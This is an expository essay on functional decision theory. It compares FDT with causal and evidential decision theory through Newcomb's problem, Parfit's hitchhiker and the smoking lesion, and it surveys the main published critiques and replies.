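# Arguments for Adopting Functional Decision Theory

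## What functional decision theory says, and what it competes with

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent asks which output of her decision-making procedure would lead to the best results. She counts the results everywhere that procedure runs, including in the head or computer of anyone predicting her. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as a rival to the two established theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). The three agree about nearly every ordinary choice but disagree in Newcomb-like problems, where something the agent cares about is correlated with her act but not caused by it.

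### Three ways to imagine an option

All three are expected utility theories. Utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an act, she lists the states the world might be in, multiplies the utility she would get in each state by the probability of that state, and adds up the results. Suppose the chance of rain is 30 per cent, and she assigns a utility of 10 to a dry walk without an umbrella, 0 to getting soaked, and 8 to a walk with an umbrella in any weather. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Carrying it has an expected utility of 8, so she carries it.

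Before she can do the sum, she has to imagine one world in which she carries the umbrella and another in which she leaves it, and decide what else differs between them. In this case nothing else does, because rain is 30 per cent likely in both. Yudkowsky and Soares call such an imagined world a hypothetical. They compare it to notes on scratch paper, which an agent makes from her beliefs for one purpose and then throws away. On their account, EDT, CDT and FDT use the same arithmetic but construct the hypothetical differently.

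Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein wrote the three rules in matching form in the preprint of *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Slightly simplified, they are:

$$U_{EDT}(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\; u(a,s)$$

$$U_{CDT}(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid do(\mathrm{Act}=a))\; u(a,s)$$

$$U_{FDT}(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid do(F(x)=a))\; u(a,s)$$

Here *a* is an act open to the agent, *s* is a state of the world, *u(a, s)* is the utility of doing *a* in state *s*, *P* is the agent's probability, and Σ means a sum over all the states. *U(a)* is the resulting score, and the agent picks the act with the highest score. The rules differ only in what goes to the right of the vertical bar.

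In the first rule, *P(s | a)* is the probability of *s* given that the agent does *a*. An EDT agent supposes she has just learned that she will do *a* and revises her beliefs as she would on any other news, so she keeps every correlation between her act and the world.

The *do* in the second rule is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention. A CDT agent has a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. She sets the node for her act to *a*, removes the arrows leading into it, and recomputes only the nodes downstream.

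An FDT agent makes the same kind of intervention, but on the output of her decision function, *F*, instead of on her act. Levinstein and Soares summarize this as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." *F* is the mathematical function that her deliberation computes, which takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. Her diagram needs arrows for logical dependence as well as causal ones. She sets the output of *F* on her actual inputs, *x*, to an act *a*, and recomputes whatever depends on that output, including the movement of her own hand.

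In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) contrasts the three theories by how they treat non-causal correlations. None of these correlations matter in CDT, all of them matter in EDT, and in FDT only those that would change if the agent's algorithm had a different output matter.

The third rule is less well founded than the second, as Yudkowsky and Soares admit. Pearl showed how to learn a causal diagram from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for a diagram with logical arrows. It is also odd to suppose that a function gives an output that, as a matter of logic, it does not give.

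### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the standard test case in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, an open one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Before she chooses, a predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time studies her, puts the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if the prediction is that she will one-box, and leaves.

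An EDT agent reasons that news of her one-boxing would make the million 99 per cent likely, and news of her two-boxing would make it 1 per cent likely. With dollars standing in for utility, one-boxing scores 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing scores 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure, which is a slip.)

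A CDT agent reasons that nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque box. If the box is full with probability *p*, one-boxing has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so she takes both boxes.

An FDT agent reasons that the predictor had a model of her decision function, so the function's output determines both what she does and, almost always, what the predictor expected. She therefore compares taking only the opaque box, with a 99 per cent chance that it is full, with taking both boxes, with a 99 per cent chance that the opaque one is empty. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 and $11,000, so she takes one box.

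The FDT agent gets the same numbers as the EDT agent, but she calculates them differently, and the difference matters in other problems. She does not believe that a signal travels from her choice back to the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she should not switch to two-boxing for the extra $1,000, even once she is confident that she will one-box and therefore that the box is full. They say that to evaluate two-boxing she must imagine her function returning "both", and in that hypothetical the box is probably empty.

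The conflict does not require 99 per cent accuracy, since with these payoffs EDT favours one box once the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05 per cent. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) uses this point to describe predictors who could exist today, working from ordinary statistical patterns, and argues that against them it is plainly rational to take both boxes. But near-perfect prediction, Neal thinks, would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If a simulated mind is conscious, the participant cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the box to be filled, so CDT itself favours one box. If Neal is right, a case that seems to support FDT can be handled without it.

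### Subjunctive dependence

FDT needs a relation between the agent and the predictor that is weaker than causation and stronger than correlation. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on the first can be fairly sure the second shows it too, because both compute the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems subjunctively depend on a function when both compute it, so that both would behave differently if its output were different.

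Two calculators built independently by humans and by aliens would also display the same answer to the sum, so the match doesn't depend on calculators descending from the same inventions. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down what her calculator displays, her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively. Mere correlation is not enough for subjunctive dependence. Suppose the calculator in Paris is pink and, by coincidence, so is one in Tokyo. If the scribe had bought a green one instead, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

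In Newcomb's problem, the agent and the predictor's model of her are like two calculators computing the same function. A functional decision theory (FDT) agent holds fixed everything that does not depend on her function's output, just as a causal decision theory (CDT) agent holds fixed everything that does not depend causally on her act.

The scope of this relation is less clear than the calculator example suggests. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a case where 99 per cent of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor considers only eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because the prediction does not depend on what her decision function returns. (An EDT agent who knows her own eye colour would do the same, since her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction. The case separates the two theories only if the agent cannot observe the trait.)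 Yet the same paper treats a prediction as dependent on the agent's function when the predictor merely looks up her choice in a reliable appointment book. Apparently the predictor need not simulate her, provided the book's entry results from how she decides.

MacAskill argues that most ways of predicting someone better than chance involve nothing resembling a run of her algorithm. A predictor might go by nationality, for example, if Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box. He concludes that an FDT agent would two-box in most versions of Newcomb's problem. A supporter can accept that, as Abram Demski suggested to him. But FDT then supports one-boxing only against a predictor whose forecast tracks the agent's reasoning, whereas the intuition in favour of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

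### Choosing acts and choosing policies

So far the agent has learned nothing about the boxes before choosing. In the next variant, the second box is transparent too. The predictor fills it if and only if she predicts that the agent will take it alone on seeing it full. The agent sees a million dollars in it.

EDT and CDT agents first update their beliefs on what they see. They then treat the million as certain whichever option they choose, so they take both boxes. An FDT agent uses the observation only to identify the input to her decision function, "full", and therefore which output she is choosing. If her function returned "both" on that input, the predictor would most likely have left the box empty, so she leaves the $1,000 even though she can see that the box is full.

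*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) presents FDT as CDT with two changes. The agent chooses a decision rule instead of a single act, and she uses a logical notion of causality instead of a physical one. The first change makes her updateless, meaning that she doesn't condition on her observations. In one of the paper's examples, updatelessness alone explains why FDT one-boxes, since an updateless version of CDT would one-box there too. Logical causality matters when the agent faces a twin who reasons exactly as she does and is choosing at the same time in another room. An argument that draws only on cases like the one-boxing example therefore supports updatelessness but leaves open whether anyone needs logical causality.

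Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT that chooses a policy, which assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. With two possible observations ("full" and "empty") and two acts, there are four policies, and the agent picks the best one. The formula given earlier instead chooses the output for one observation at a time, so the agent has to guess her outputs for the others. In the transparent problem, leaving the $1,000 on seeing a full box scores $990,000 plus $10 × *q*, where *q* is the probability she gives to taking both boxes if she sees an empty one. The guess matters little there, because it changes the score by at most $10.

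In other dilemmas, choosing an action for each observation separately could cause problems. Suppose two copies of an agent, one shown a red light and the other a green one, win a prize only if they press different buttons. If the agent chooses an action for each color separately, each choice depends on what her function returns for the other color. Choosing "left on red, right on green" as a whole settles both at once. Yudkowsky and Soares say the difference matters only in certain dilemmas with several agents, none of which appear in their paper.

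### Where the theory comes from, and how philosophers have received it

FDT was developed mostly outside universities, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, and in the online discussions around it. It descends directly from timeless decision theory. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) extended causal diagrams to represent correlated computations, and represented the decision-maker as one of those computations. Wei Dai had proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, picked out policy selection and logical counterfactuals as the two promising ideas. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describes FDT as a successor to timeless decision theory, which "made the mistake of conditioning on observations", and as a generalisation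 of updateless decision theory with fewer philosophical commitments. Yudkowsky and Soares released their long paper in 2017 and revised it in 2018. Levinstein and Soares (2020) brought the theory to a leading philosophy journal when they published *Cheating Death in Damascus* in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

The long paper fared worse. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed it for a journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors, who had already seen one round of revisions, rejected it. He later published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory*. Schwarz attributed the rejection mainly to the paper's lack of clarity and accuracy. He also thinks the theory is wrong, but treats that as a separate point. He complains that FDT closely resembles two earlier proposals, David Gauthier's in *Morals by Agreement* and Justin Fisher's "disposition-based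 decision theory", and that the version he read mentioned neither. He also questions Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT is covered by a theorem of James Joyce's, which derives expected utility maximisation from more basic constraints on preference. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem assumes that when an agent supposes an act, she supposes a world where she performs it, while FDT sometimes has her imagine a world where the occasion for the act never arises.

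MacAskill wrote in 2019 that many people in the "rationality community" around these writings took FDT very seriously, but that academic decision theorists did not. This seems not to have changed much. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a 2026 blog post, puts the number of academic decision theorists who adopt FDT at "literally zero". This is an opponent's impression, not a survey result. The blogger first counted Levinstein as an adherent, then issued a correction. If that correction is accurate, even one of the theory's two published expositors in academic philosophy does not hold it. CDT has not won general acceptance either. Neal, who defends it, observes that fifty-seven years of debate over Newcomb's problem have produced no consensus.

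Some of the distance may come from the two groups asking different questions. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who attributes much of the academics' lack of interest to a disagreement over what the project of decision theory is and what a word like "right" means in it. Someone designing an agent and someone advising a person already facing two boxes could agree on all the facts and still give different answers.

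### The arguments, and the standards they compete with

Supporters of FDT argue that its followers end up richer in particular problems, and perhaps over whole classes of problems. They also argue that an agent who could choose her decision rule in advance would choose FDT and would not later wish to replace it. They say an agent who follows FDT would never pay to avoid learning something and would cooperate with copies of herself, and predictors could not drain her money or profitably blackmail her. Their last argument is that choosing really is determining the output of a computation. Yudkowsky and Soares rely mostly on the first argument, from utility. In their view, the arguments from precommitment and from the value of information get their force from it.

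Critics of FDT judge choices by other standards, and for defenders of CDT the main one is causal dominance. One act causally dominates another if it does at least as well in every state the agent cannot affect, and better in some. Two-boxing passes this test because it yields $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the test assumes what it is supposed to prove. It varies the agent's act while holding the output of her decision function fixed, which they liken to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the true sum remains 7336. They say that every way of constructing hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance, and that two-boxing loses under theirs. Schwarz replies that this misdescribes CDT. He says that when a causal decision theorist asks what would happen if someone took one box, she is imagining a person whose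 decision function does output one-boxing, which is not impossible.

EDT judges acts by their news value, so the best act is the one the agent would be gladdest to learn she had performed. FDT and CDT agents both reject this standard when an act would bring good news without making the world better, and the philosopher David Lewis dismissed pursuing news value as "an irrational policy of managing the news".

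MacAskill judges an act by its value given what the agent already knows. His principle of Guaranteed Payoffs requires an agent who is certain of the state she is in and of what each act would bring her to choose the act that brings the most. CDT and EDT agents follow this principle. An FDT agent violates it when she faces two full transparent boxes and is certain of what they hold, because she leaves behind the one containing $1,000.

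## The argument from higher payoffs in particular problems

Yudkowsky and Soares rest most of their case for FDT on results. They would plausibly endorse even tying one's own hands or blindfolding oneself, they say, if agents got more of what they wanted that way. The argument from utility has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In Newcomb-like problems, agents who follow FDT end up with more utility than agents who follow CDT or EDT.
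2. The best theory of instrumental rationality, which is rationality in getting what one wants, is the one whose followers end up with the most utility.
3. So FDT is a better theory than CDT or EDT.

Arithmetic goes a long way towards settling the first premise, one problem at a time. Most of the philosophical dispute is about the second.

### Newcomb's problem, the hitchhiker and the smoking lesion

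In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. This case counts against CDT only, since EDT agents take one box as well.

Yudkowsky and Soares use Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, against both rival theories. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers the agent a lift to the city in return for $1,000, to be withdrawn from a cash machine there. The driver cannot enforce the deal after they arrive, but can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

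Suppose the agent's decision function returns "pay" once she is in the city. The driver believes her promise 99 per cent of the time, and otherwise mistakes her for a liar and leaves her to die. Her expected payoff is 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990. If her function returns "refuse", the driver correctly disbelieves her 99 per cent of the time, and her expected payoff is 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000. Even at the cash machine, an FDT agent compares these two figures and pays. A CDT agent at the cash machine keeps her money, because paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened.

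An EDT agent also refuses to pay, even though paying is correlated with being rescued, because that correlation holds among people who are still in the desert. Once she reaches the city, she is certain of her rescue whether she pays or not, so the news that she will pay would mean only that she is about to lose $1,000. She would have been delighted to get that news in the desert, but she doesn't make the choice there. If she can foresee this, she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost certainly leaves her behind.

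The dollar figures have to include everything the agent cares about. If cheating her rescuer would cause her more than $1,000 worth of shame, she pays under any of the three theories. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that such moral feelings are one reason some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes when the boxes are transparent, although they regard the two problems as equivalent. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust. By the same reasoning, the common intuition that the hitchhiker should pay is poor evidence for FDT, so the argument has to rely on the payoffs.

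The third case, the smoking lesion, comes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In his imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking and causes a fatal lung cancer in 99 per cent of those who have it. Only 1 per cent of other people get this cancer. The agent cannot observe whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

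A CDT agent smokes, because smoking gains her $1,000 and does not change her risk of cancer. An FDT agent smokes too, because the cancer does not depend on the output of her decision function. An EDT agent refrains, because she treats smoking as evidence that she has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same probabilities as in Newcomb's problem, so she calculates an expected value of $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking.

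| Problem | CDT agent | EDT agent | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | takes both boxes: $11,000 | takes one box: $990,000 | takes one box: $990,000 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | refuses to pay: −$990,000 | refuses to pay: −$990,000 | pays: −$10,990 |
| Smoking lesion | smokes: gains $1,000 at the same risk of cancer | refrains: forgoes the $1,000 | smokes: gains $1,000 at the same risk of cancer |

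### How much the lesion case counts against EDT

The bottom row is weak evidence, as Yudkowsky and Soares more or less admit. Their abstract lists the smoking lesion among FDT's successes, but after formalising the problem they call it "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

The lesion works through the agent's desires, so the problem requires her to choose without knowing what she wants. Ellery Eells objected that this is contrived. On his "tickle defence", an EDT agent who notices her craving for a cigarette already has evidence of the lesion. Smoking gives her no further evidence, so she may as well smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the problem gives the EDT agent false beliefs. If she lives among other EDT agents, none of them smoke, so smoking cannot be correlated with the lesion in her population. For her beliefs to be accurate, her neighbours must decide in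 some other way, and she must not know it.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a defence of a modified FDT posted in July 2026, also calls the problem unfair to EDT, arguing that the agent does not know about the lesion. That objection doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares's version, in which the agent knows that a lesion explains the correlation but not whether she has it.

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (Bentham's Bulldog, 29 June 2026) argues that EDT agents do better in the lesion case because they smoke less and so are healthier on average. This confuses people who refrain from smoking with people who follow EDT. Suppose half of a group of EDT agents and half of a group of FDT agents have the lesion. Half of each group gets cancer, and the EDT agents have also gone without cigarettes. The EDT agents would be healthier only if the lesion made people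 less likely to follow EDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer a replacement that needs no hidden desires. An agent can take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes her brain and reverses her choice, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. An EDT agent who believes that she almost always takes the $1 would see taking the $100 as a sign that a ray had hit her, with a net loss of $900, so she takes the $1 and her belief stays true. CDT and FDT agents ignore this correlation and take the $100.

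An EDT agent avoids this trap if she starts out expecting to take the $100. Taking the $1 would then be evidence that a ray had changed her choice, so she takes the $100. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the problem with EDT is that her choice depends on her starting beliefs. That is a flaw, but a less serious one than ending up poorer whatever she believed at the start.

Without the lesion problem, the table is weaker evidence against EDT than it seems. The EDT agent loses money in the hitchhiker problem only because she updates on having reached the city. Bentham's Bulldog mentions an updateless version of EDT. An agent who followed it would take one box in Newcomb's problem and pay the driver, so she would get exactly the same payoffs as the FDT agent.

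### "Why aren't you rich?"

CDT recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. One-boxers tease two-boxers by asking, "If you're so rational, why aren't you rich?", and both sides agree that two-boxers tend to end up with less money.

A causal decision theorist can answer that she never had the chance to get $1,000,000. The opaque box was already empty when she chose, so the most she could get was $1,000, and she got it. The one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000 could have taken $1,001,000 but left $1,000 behind. On this view, the difference in their wealth reflects what the predictor gave them, not how well they chose. Yudkowsky and Soares trace the reply to Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) and David Lewis (1981), who argued that such problems unfairly punish rational behaviour, and to James Joyce (1999), who held that the predictor rewards irrationality.

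Imagine 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers facing the 99 per cent accurate predictor, with the results coming out exactly as expected:

| | Box was full | Box was empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

The one-boxers are far richer overall. But among people who faced a full box, the two-boxers got $1,000 more, and the same is true among people who faced an empty one. A causal decision theorist thinks it is fair to compare only people who faced the same contents, since they had the same opportunities. A supporter of FDT thinks this leaves out what matters, because the contents of the box depend on the function that the agent is now computing. To her, it is like judging the benefits of exercise by comparing only people who are equally fit. But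 exercise causes fitness, and choosing does not cause the box to be full, so the analogy will persuade only someone who already thinks that non-causal dependence should count.

Yudkowsky and Soares have two arguments against the charge that the predictor rewards irrationality. One is that the charge needs independent evidence that the rewarded theory is flawed. They imagine an "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could reward exactly those people, and their wealth would not show that they were rational. We can call their success a fluke because everyone already knows that the alphabetical rule gives bad answers elsewhere. CDT's defenders could say the same of EDT, pointing to the smoking lesion. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anyone who brings the charge against a new theory with no such record of failure is assuming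 that one-boxing is irrational.

This argument would be stronger if they did not later advise dropping the smoking lesion, which they also use as independent evidence against EDT. Critics of FDT think they have independent evidence against it in MacAskill's Bomb case, where an FDT agent knowingly takes a box containing a live bomb to avoid a $100 fee. So whether the charge begs the question depends on how one judges Bomb.

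The other argument is that Newcomb's predictor fills the box according to what the agent is expected to do, whereas the alphabetical rule's benefactor pays people for how they decide. Anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an agent may be unable to choose her decision procedure, but they find it odd to claim that she can't choose which act she performs.

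They also reject the claim that one-boxing is as foolish as refraining from smoking in the lesion case. If a CDT agent were offered a binding contract to take one box before the predictor had made any prediction, she would sign it eagerly, because signing would cause the box to be full. If she were offered a binding contract to give up smoking before the cancer had spread, she would turn it down, because it would do nothing for her health. So by her own standards, the problems differ in a way that matters to a decision. She can reply that the contract affects the box only because she signs it before the prediction, and that a choice made afterward has no effect.

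The causalist reply has the same structure in the hitchhiker problem but is harder to accept there. A CDT agent whom the driver leaves in the desert never reaches the cash machine, so she never makes the choice that Yudkowsky and Soares criticise. She may die without having made any choice that CDT counts as wrong.

### Dominance, causal and functional

The columns in the table of one-boxers and two-boxers also show the dominance argument for two-boxing. The argument doesn't use probabilities, so it supports two-boxing regardless of how likely the agent thinks it is that the box is full or how accurate the predictor is.

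Yudkowsky and Soares reply that FDT has its own version of the dominance principle. In this version, one output of the agent's function dominates another if switching to it is sometimes better and never worse, holding fixed how other things depend on the output. They say FDT agents never choose an option that is dominated in this sense. EDT has a version too, under which refusing to smoke "dominates" smoking in the lesion case. Because every theory satisfies its own version, they conclude that dominance is not a neutral way to choose between theories.

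The counterparts are weaker than they sound. For an FDT agent facing the 99 per cent accurate predictor, the relevant states are "the predictor is right this time" and "the predictor is wrong this time", since neither depends on her output. The payoffs are:

| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Function returns "one box" | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Function returns "both boxes" | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

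One-boxing is better in the left-hand column and worse in the right-hand one, so neither output dominates the other. One-boxing comes out ahead only when the agent weights the columns by their probabilities, and it falls behind if the predictor's accuracy is below 50.05 per cent. If the predictor is perfect, the right-hand column disappears and one-boxing does dominate. With a fallible predictor, what Yudkowsky and Soares call dominance is a comparison of expected utilities, and they define their version for EDT that way. Causal dominance does not depend on probabilities like this.

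Causal dominance is still not neutral, because it depends on dividing the possibilities by the contents of the box. That division seems natural only to someone who thinks the contents should stay fixed when she imagines choosing differently. Yudkowsky and Soares show what this involves with a perfect predictor. A CDT agent who leaves with $1,000 is asked what would have happened if she had taken one box. She says she would have left with nothing, and is glad she took both. But her answer describes a world in which the perfect predictor made an error.

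This difficulty remains even though, as Schwarz points out, a causal decision theorist imagines someone whose decision function really returns "one box". If the function returned "one box", a perfect model of it would have returned the same, but the causal decision theorist must still imagine the prediction unchanged. With a 99 per cent accurate predictor, she only has to imagine an unlikely mistake.

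So the FDT reply restores a tie, because it stops causal dominance from refuting one-boxing but gives nobody a reason to one-box. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to accept this, because they immediately turn to the utility that theories "tend to achieve in practice" as the better test. That move helps them only if utility achieved is a more neutral standard than dominance.

### Which agents, and which average

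In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill says he agrees with something like the spirit of the standard, but he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares conflate several standards. Sometimes they compare people who follow FDT with people who follow other theories. Elsewhere they average over many repetitions of a single dilemma, or count what an agent would have received in worlds other than her own. He thinks they most often mean that an agent would get the most utility over her lifetime if she used FDT to make her decisions.

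MacAskill argues that, on that reading, FDT's proponents are recommending a decision procedure, while CDT and EDT are criteria for which acts are right. He illustrates the difference with chess. Checkmate is the criterion for winning, but a player who wants to win follows rules of thumb, such as keeping her queen back early in the game. The best decision procedure for a human being would be a collection of rough heuristics rather than FDT, CDT or EDT, because nobody can do the calculations those theories require.

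The procedure that brings the most utility also depends on what the world is like. Yudkowsky and Soares write that even supporters of CDT and EDT would be delighted to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT. They find it absurd that a parent might have to hide decision theory textbooks in case the daughter adopted the "correct" theory and suffered for it. MacAskill answers that he would hope his daughter followed EDT if she might have a gene that causes cancer, but CDT if long-dead predictors had filled her boxes and he knew what was in them.

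Part of this disagreement comes from the wording. What a parent would be glad to hear depends on news value, a standard that FDT agents reject. Supporters of FDT would do better to ask which theory a parent would choose for her daughter. If she chose before the predictor made its prediction, she would want a theory that leads her daughter to take one box in Newcomb's problem and to smoke in the lesion case, since the choice of theory would not alter the lesion. Unlike its rivals, FDT passes this test. But a parent who chose after the predictor had filled the boxes would want her daughter to take both, so the test favors FDT only if the parent chooses before the prediction.

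Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill, proposed that a theory does well if its policies have the highest expected utility according to the prior, meaning the probabilities that define the problem before the agent has observed anything. MacAskill thinks this measure would lead to silly choices. Suppose someone's prior was that she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but she has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. Choosing avocado still seems to have the higher expected utility according to her prior.

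Demski answers that the measure applies to policies, which can assign different acts to different observations. The policy "eat whichever one you turn out to like" has a higher expected utility under the prior than "eat avocado whatever happens", so she should eat the hummus. Applying the measure to policies resolves the sandwich case and gives "gets the most utility" a clear meaning in problems like the hitchhiker. Demski concedes that it does not settle cases with several players or where the agent is unsure of logical facts.

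Making the measure clear makes the result less impressive. If an agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility under her prior, it is no surprise that she scores highest on that measure. Bentham's Bulldog makes the same complaint about all the theories. A CDT agent does best if one counts the utility that acts cause, and an EDT agent does best if one counts the utility that acts indicate. Arguing for a theory on the grounds that its agents do best by its own measure therefore begs the question.

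### Replies to the "not even wrong" essay

Bentham's Bulldog has a more basic objection to the first premise, arguing that FDT makes no recommendations, and so cannot produce any payoff, because nobody can say which other computations would differ if a person's decision function gave a different output. jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, agrees that the formula is ill-defined, because the logical counterfactuals it needs do not exist. She applies this criticism only to Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, not to related theories such as updateless decision theory.

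Yudkowsky and Soares computed the payoffs in the FDT column from diagrams they drew by hand, with an arrow from the agent's function to the prediction and none to the lesion. If these critics are right, the payoffs show only what an agent would earn if someone gave her the right diagram, not how she could work it out herself.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* offers a procedure that avoids logical counterfactuals. The agent first works out what a CDT agent would do and the expected utility of doing it. She then looks for processes in the world that probably compute the same thing as her own decision-making, using ordinary evidence such as shared code, tests or the predictor's record in controlled trials. She departs from the CDT choice only if acting on such a match has higher expected utility, allowing for the chance that the match is not real.

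This standard is easy to meet in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent expects an empty box if she decides as a CDT agent would, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000. If the predictor is running a faithful simulation of her with probability *r*, one-boxing is worth at least *r* × $1,000,000, so she should take one box whenever *r* is above 0.1 per cent. She still smokes in the lesion case, because no test would show that the lesion copies her reasoning. Followers of this modified theory would therefore get the payoffs in the FDT column for both problems. But the procedure is still only a sketch, and its results depend heavily on how well the agent can recognise a real match.

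Bentham's Bulldog also observes that following FDT can leave an agent worse off. A government might torture everyone who believed in FDT, or a predictor might give a million dollars to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* adds a demon who pays a billion dollars to every follower of CDT or EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that no theory does best in every problem, and they limit their claim to "fair" problems, where payoffs depend only on what the agent does or would do in the problem itself. They therefore have to restrict the second premise to such problems. Everyone in the dispute now agrees that a rational person can end up poorer than an irrational one, but they disagree about whether Newcomb's problem is an example.

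The essay's last objection is that the argument ignores the difference between a disposition that is good to have and an act that is rational to perform. MacAskill builds this difference into his own theory, global CDT. Its followers evaluate acts, characters, rules and everything else separately, each by its effects. They can agree that being the sort of person who keeps her word to the driver is beneficial, and can advise people to become like that if they can. They can also accept every figure in the payoff table without giving up CDT.

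A critic of functional decision theory must still account for the woman at the cash machine in Parfit's hitchhiker, who is alive because she became trustworthy. MacAskill answers that handing over the $1,000 is an irrational act that results from a rational disposition.

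## Comparing theories over whole classes of problems

Supporters of any decision theory can list problems in which its followers do well, so such a list alone does not favour FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares made this point themselves with alphabetical decision theory, whose followers get rich if a predictor chooses to reward them. To reach a general conclusion, they have to name a class of problems and show that FDT agents do at least as well as anyone else in every problem in that class.

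### A losing problem for every theory

The class cannot include every problem. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, shows how to build, for any decision theory X, a problem in which followers of some rival theory do better. An agent may take only one of two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The organiser has worked out what X permits in this problem. She left the opaque box empty if X permits taking it, and otherwise put $2,000 in it. The agent knows all this.

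If X recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, and people whose theory recommends the opaque box get $2,000. If X recommends the opaque box, its followers get nothing, and people whose theory recommends the transparent box get $1,000. If X permits either box, the opaque one is empty. So someone who always takes the transparent box does at least as well as every follower of X, and better than any who take the opaque box.

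Suppose X is FDT. An FDT agent knows that the contents of the opaque box depend on the output of her decision function. If the output were "opaque", the box would be empty, so she takes the transparent box and leaves with $1,000. A CDT agent can work out what FDT recommends, conclude that the opaque box holds $2,000, and take it. But when X is CDT, concluding that CDT recommends the transparent box implies that the opaque box is full, which gives her a reason to take the opaque box, while concluding that CDT recommends the opaque box implies that it is empty, which gives her a reason to take the transparent one.

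The organiser only has to work out what X recommends. She doesn't need to predict anyone or even know who will play. Every player faces the same boxes with the same contents. Skalse points out that this rules out James Joyce's answer to Newcomb's problem, that the richer players simply had better options.

### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to fair problems, which they define informally as those where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They suggest that one theory might match or beat all its rivals in every fair problem, if fairness can be defined precisely. They also report that they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival. This unsuccessful search by the theory's own inventors is evidence that no such problem exists, but it does not prove it.

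The definition allows Newcomb's predictor but rules out a mind reader who pays people for following EDT, because she rewards a theory and not an act. If every CDT agent takes both boxes, a predictor who punishes two-boxing and one who punishes belief in CDT will treat CDT agents the same way. They differ only when a CDT agent takes one box, for example because she has signed a binding contract to do so. The predictor who punishes two-boxing then fills her box, while the one who punishes belief in CDT leaves it empty.

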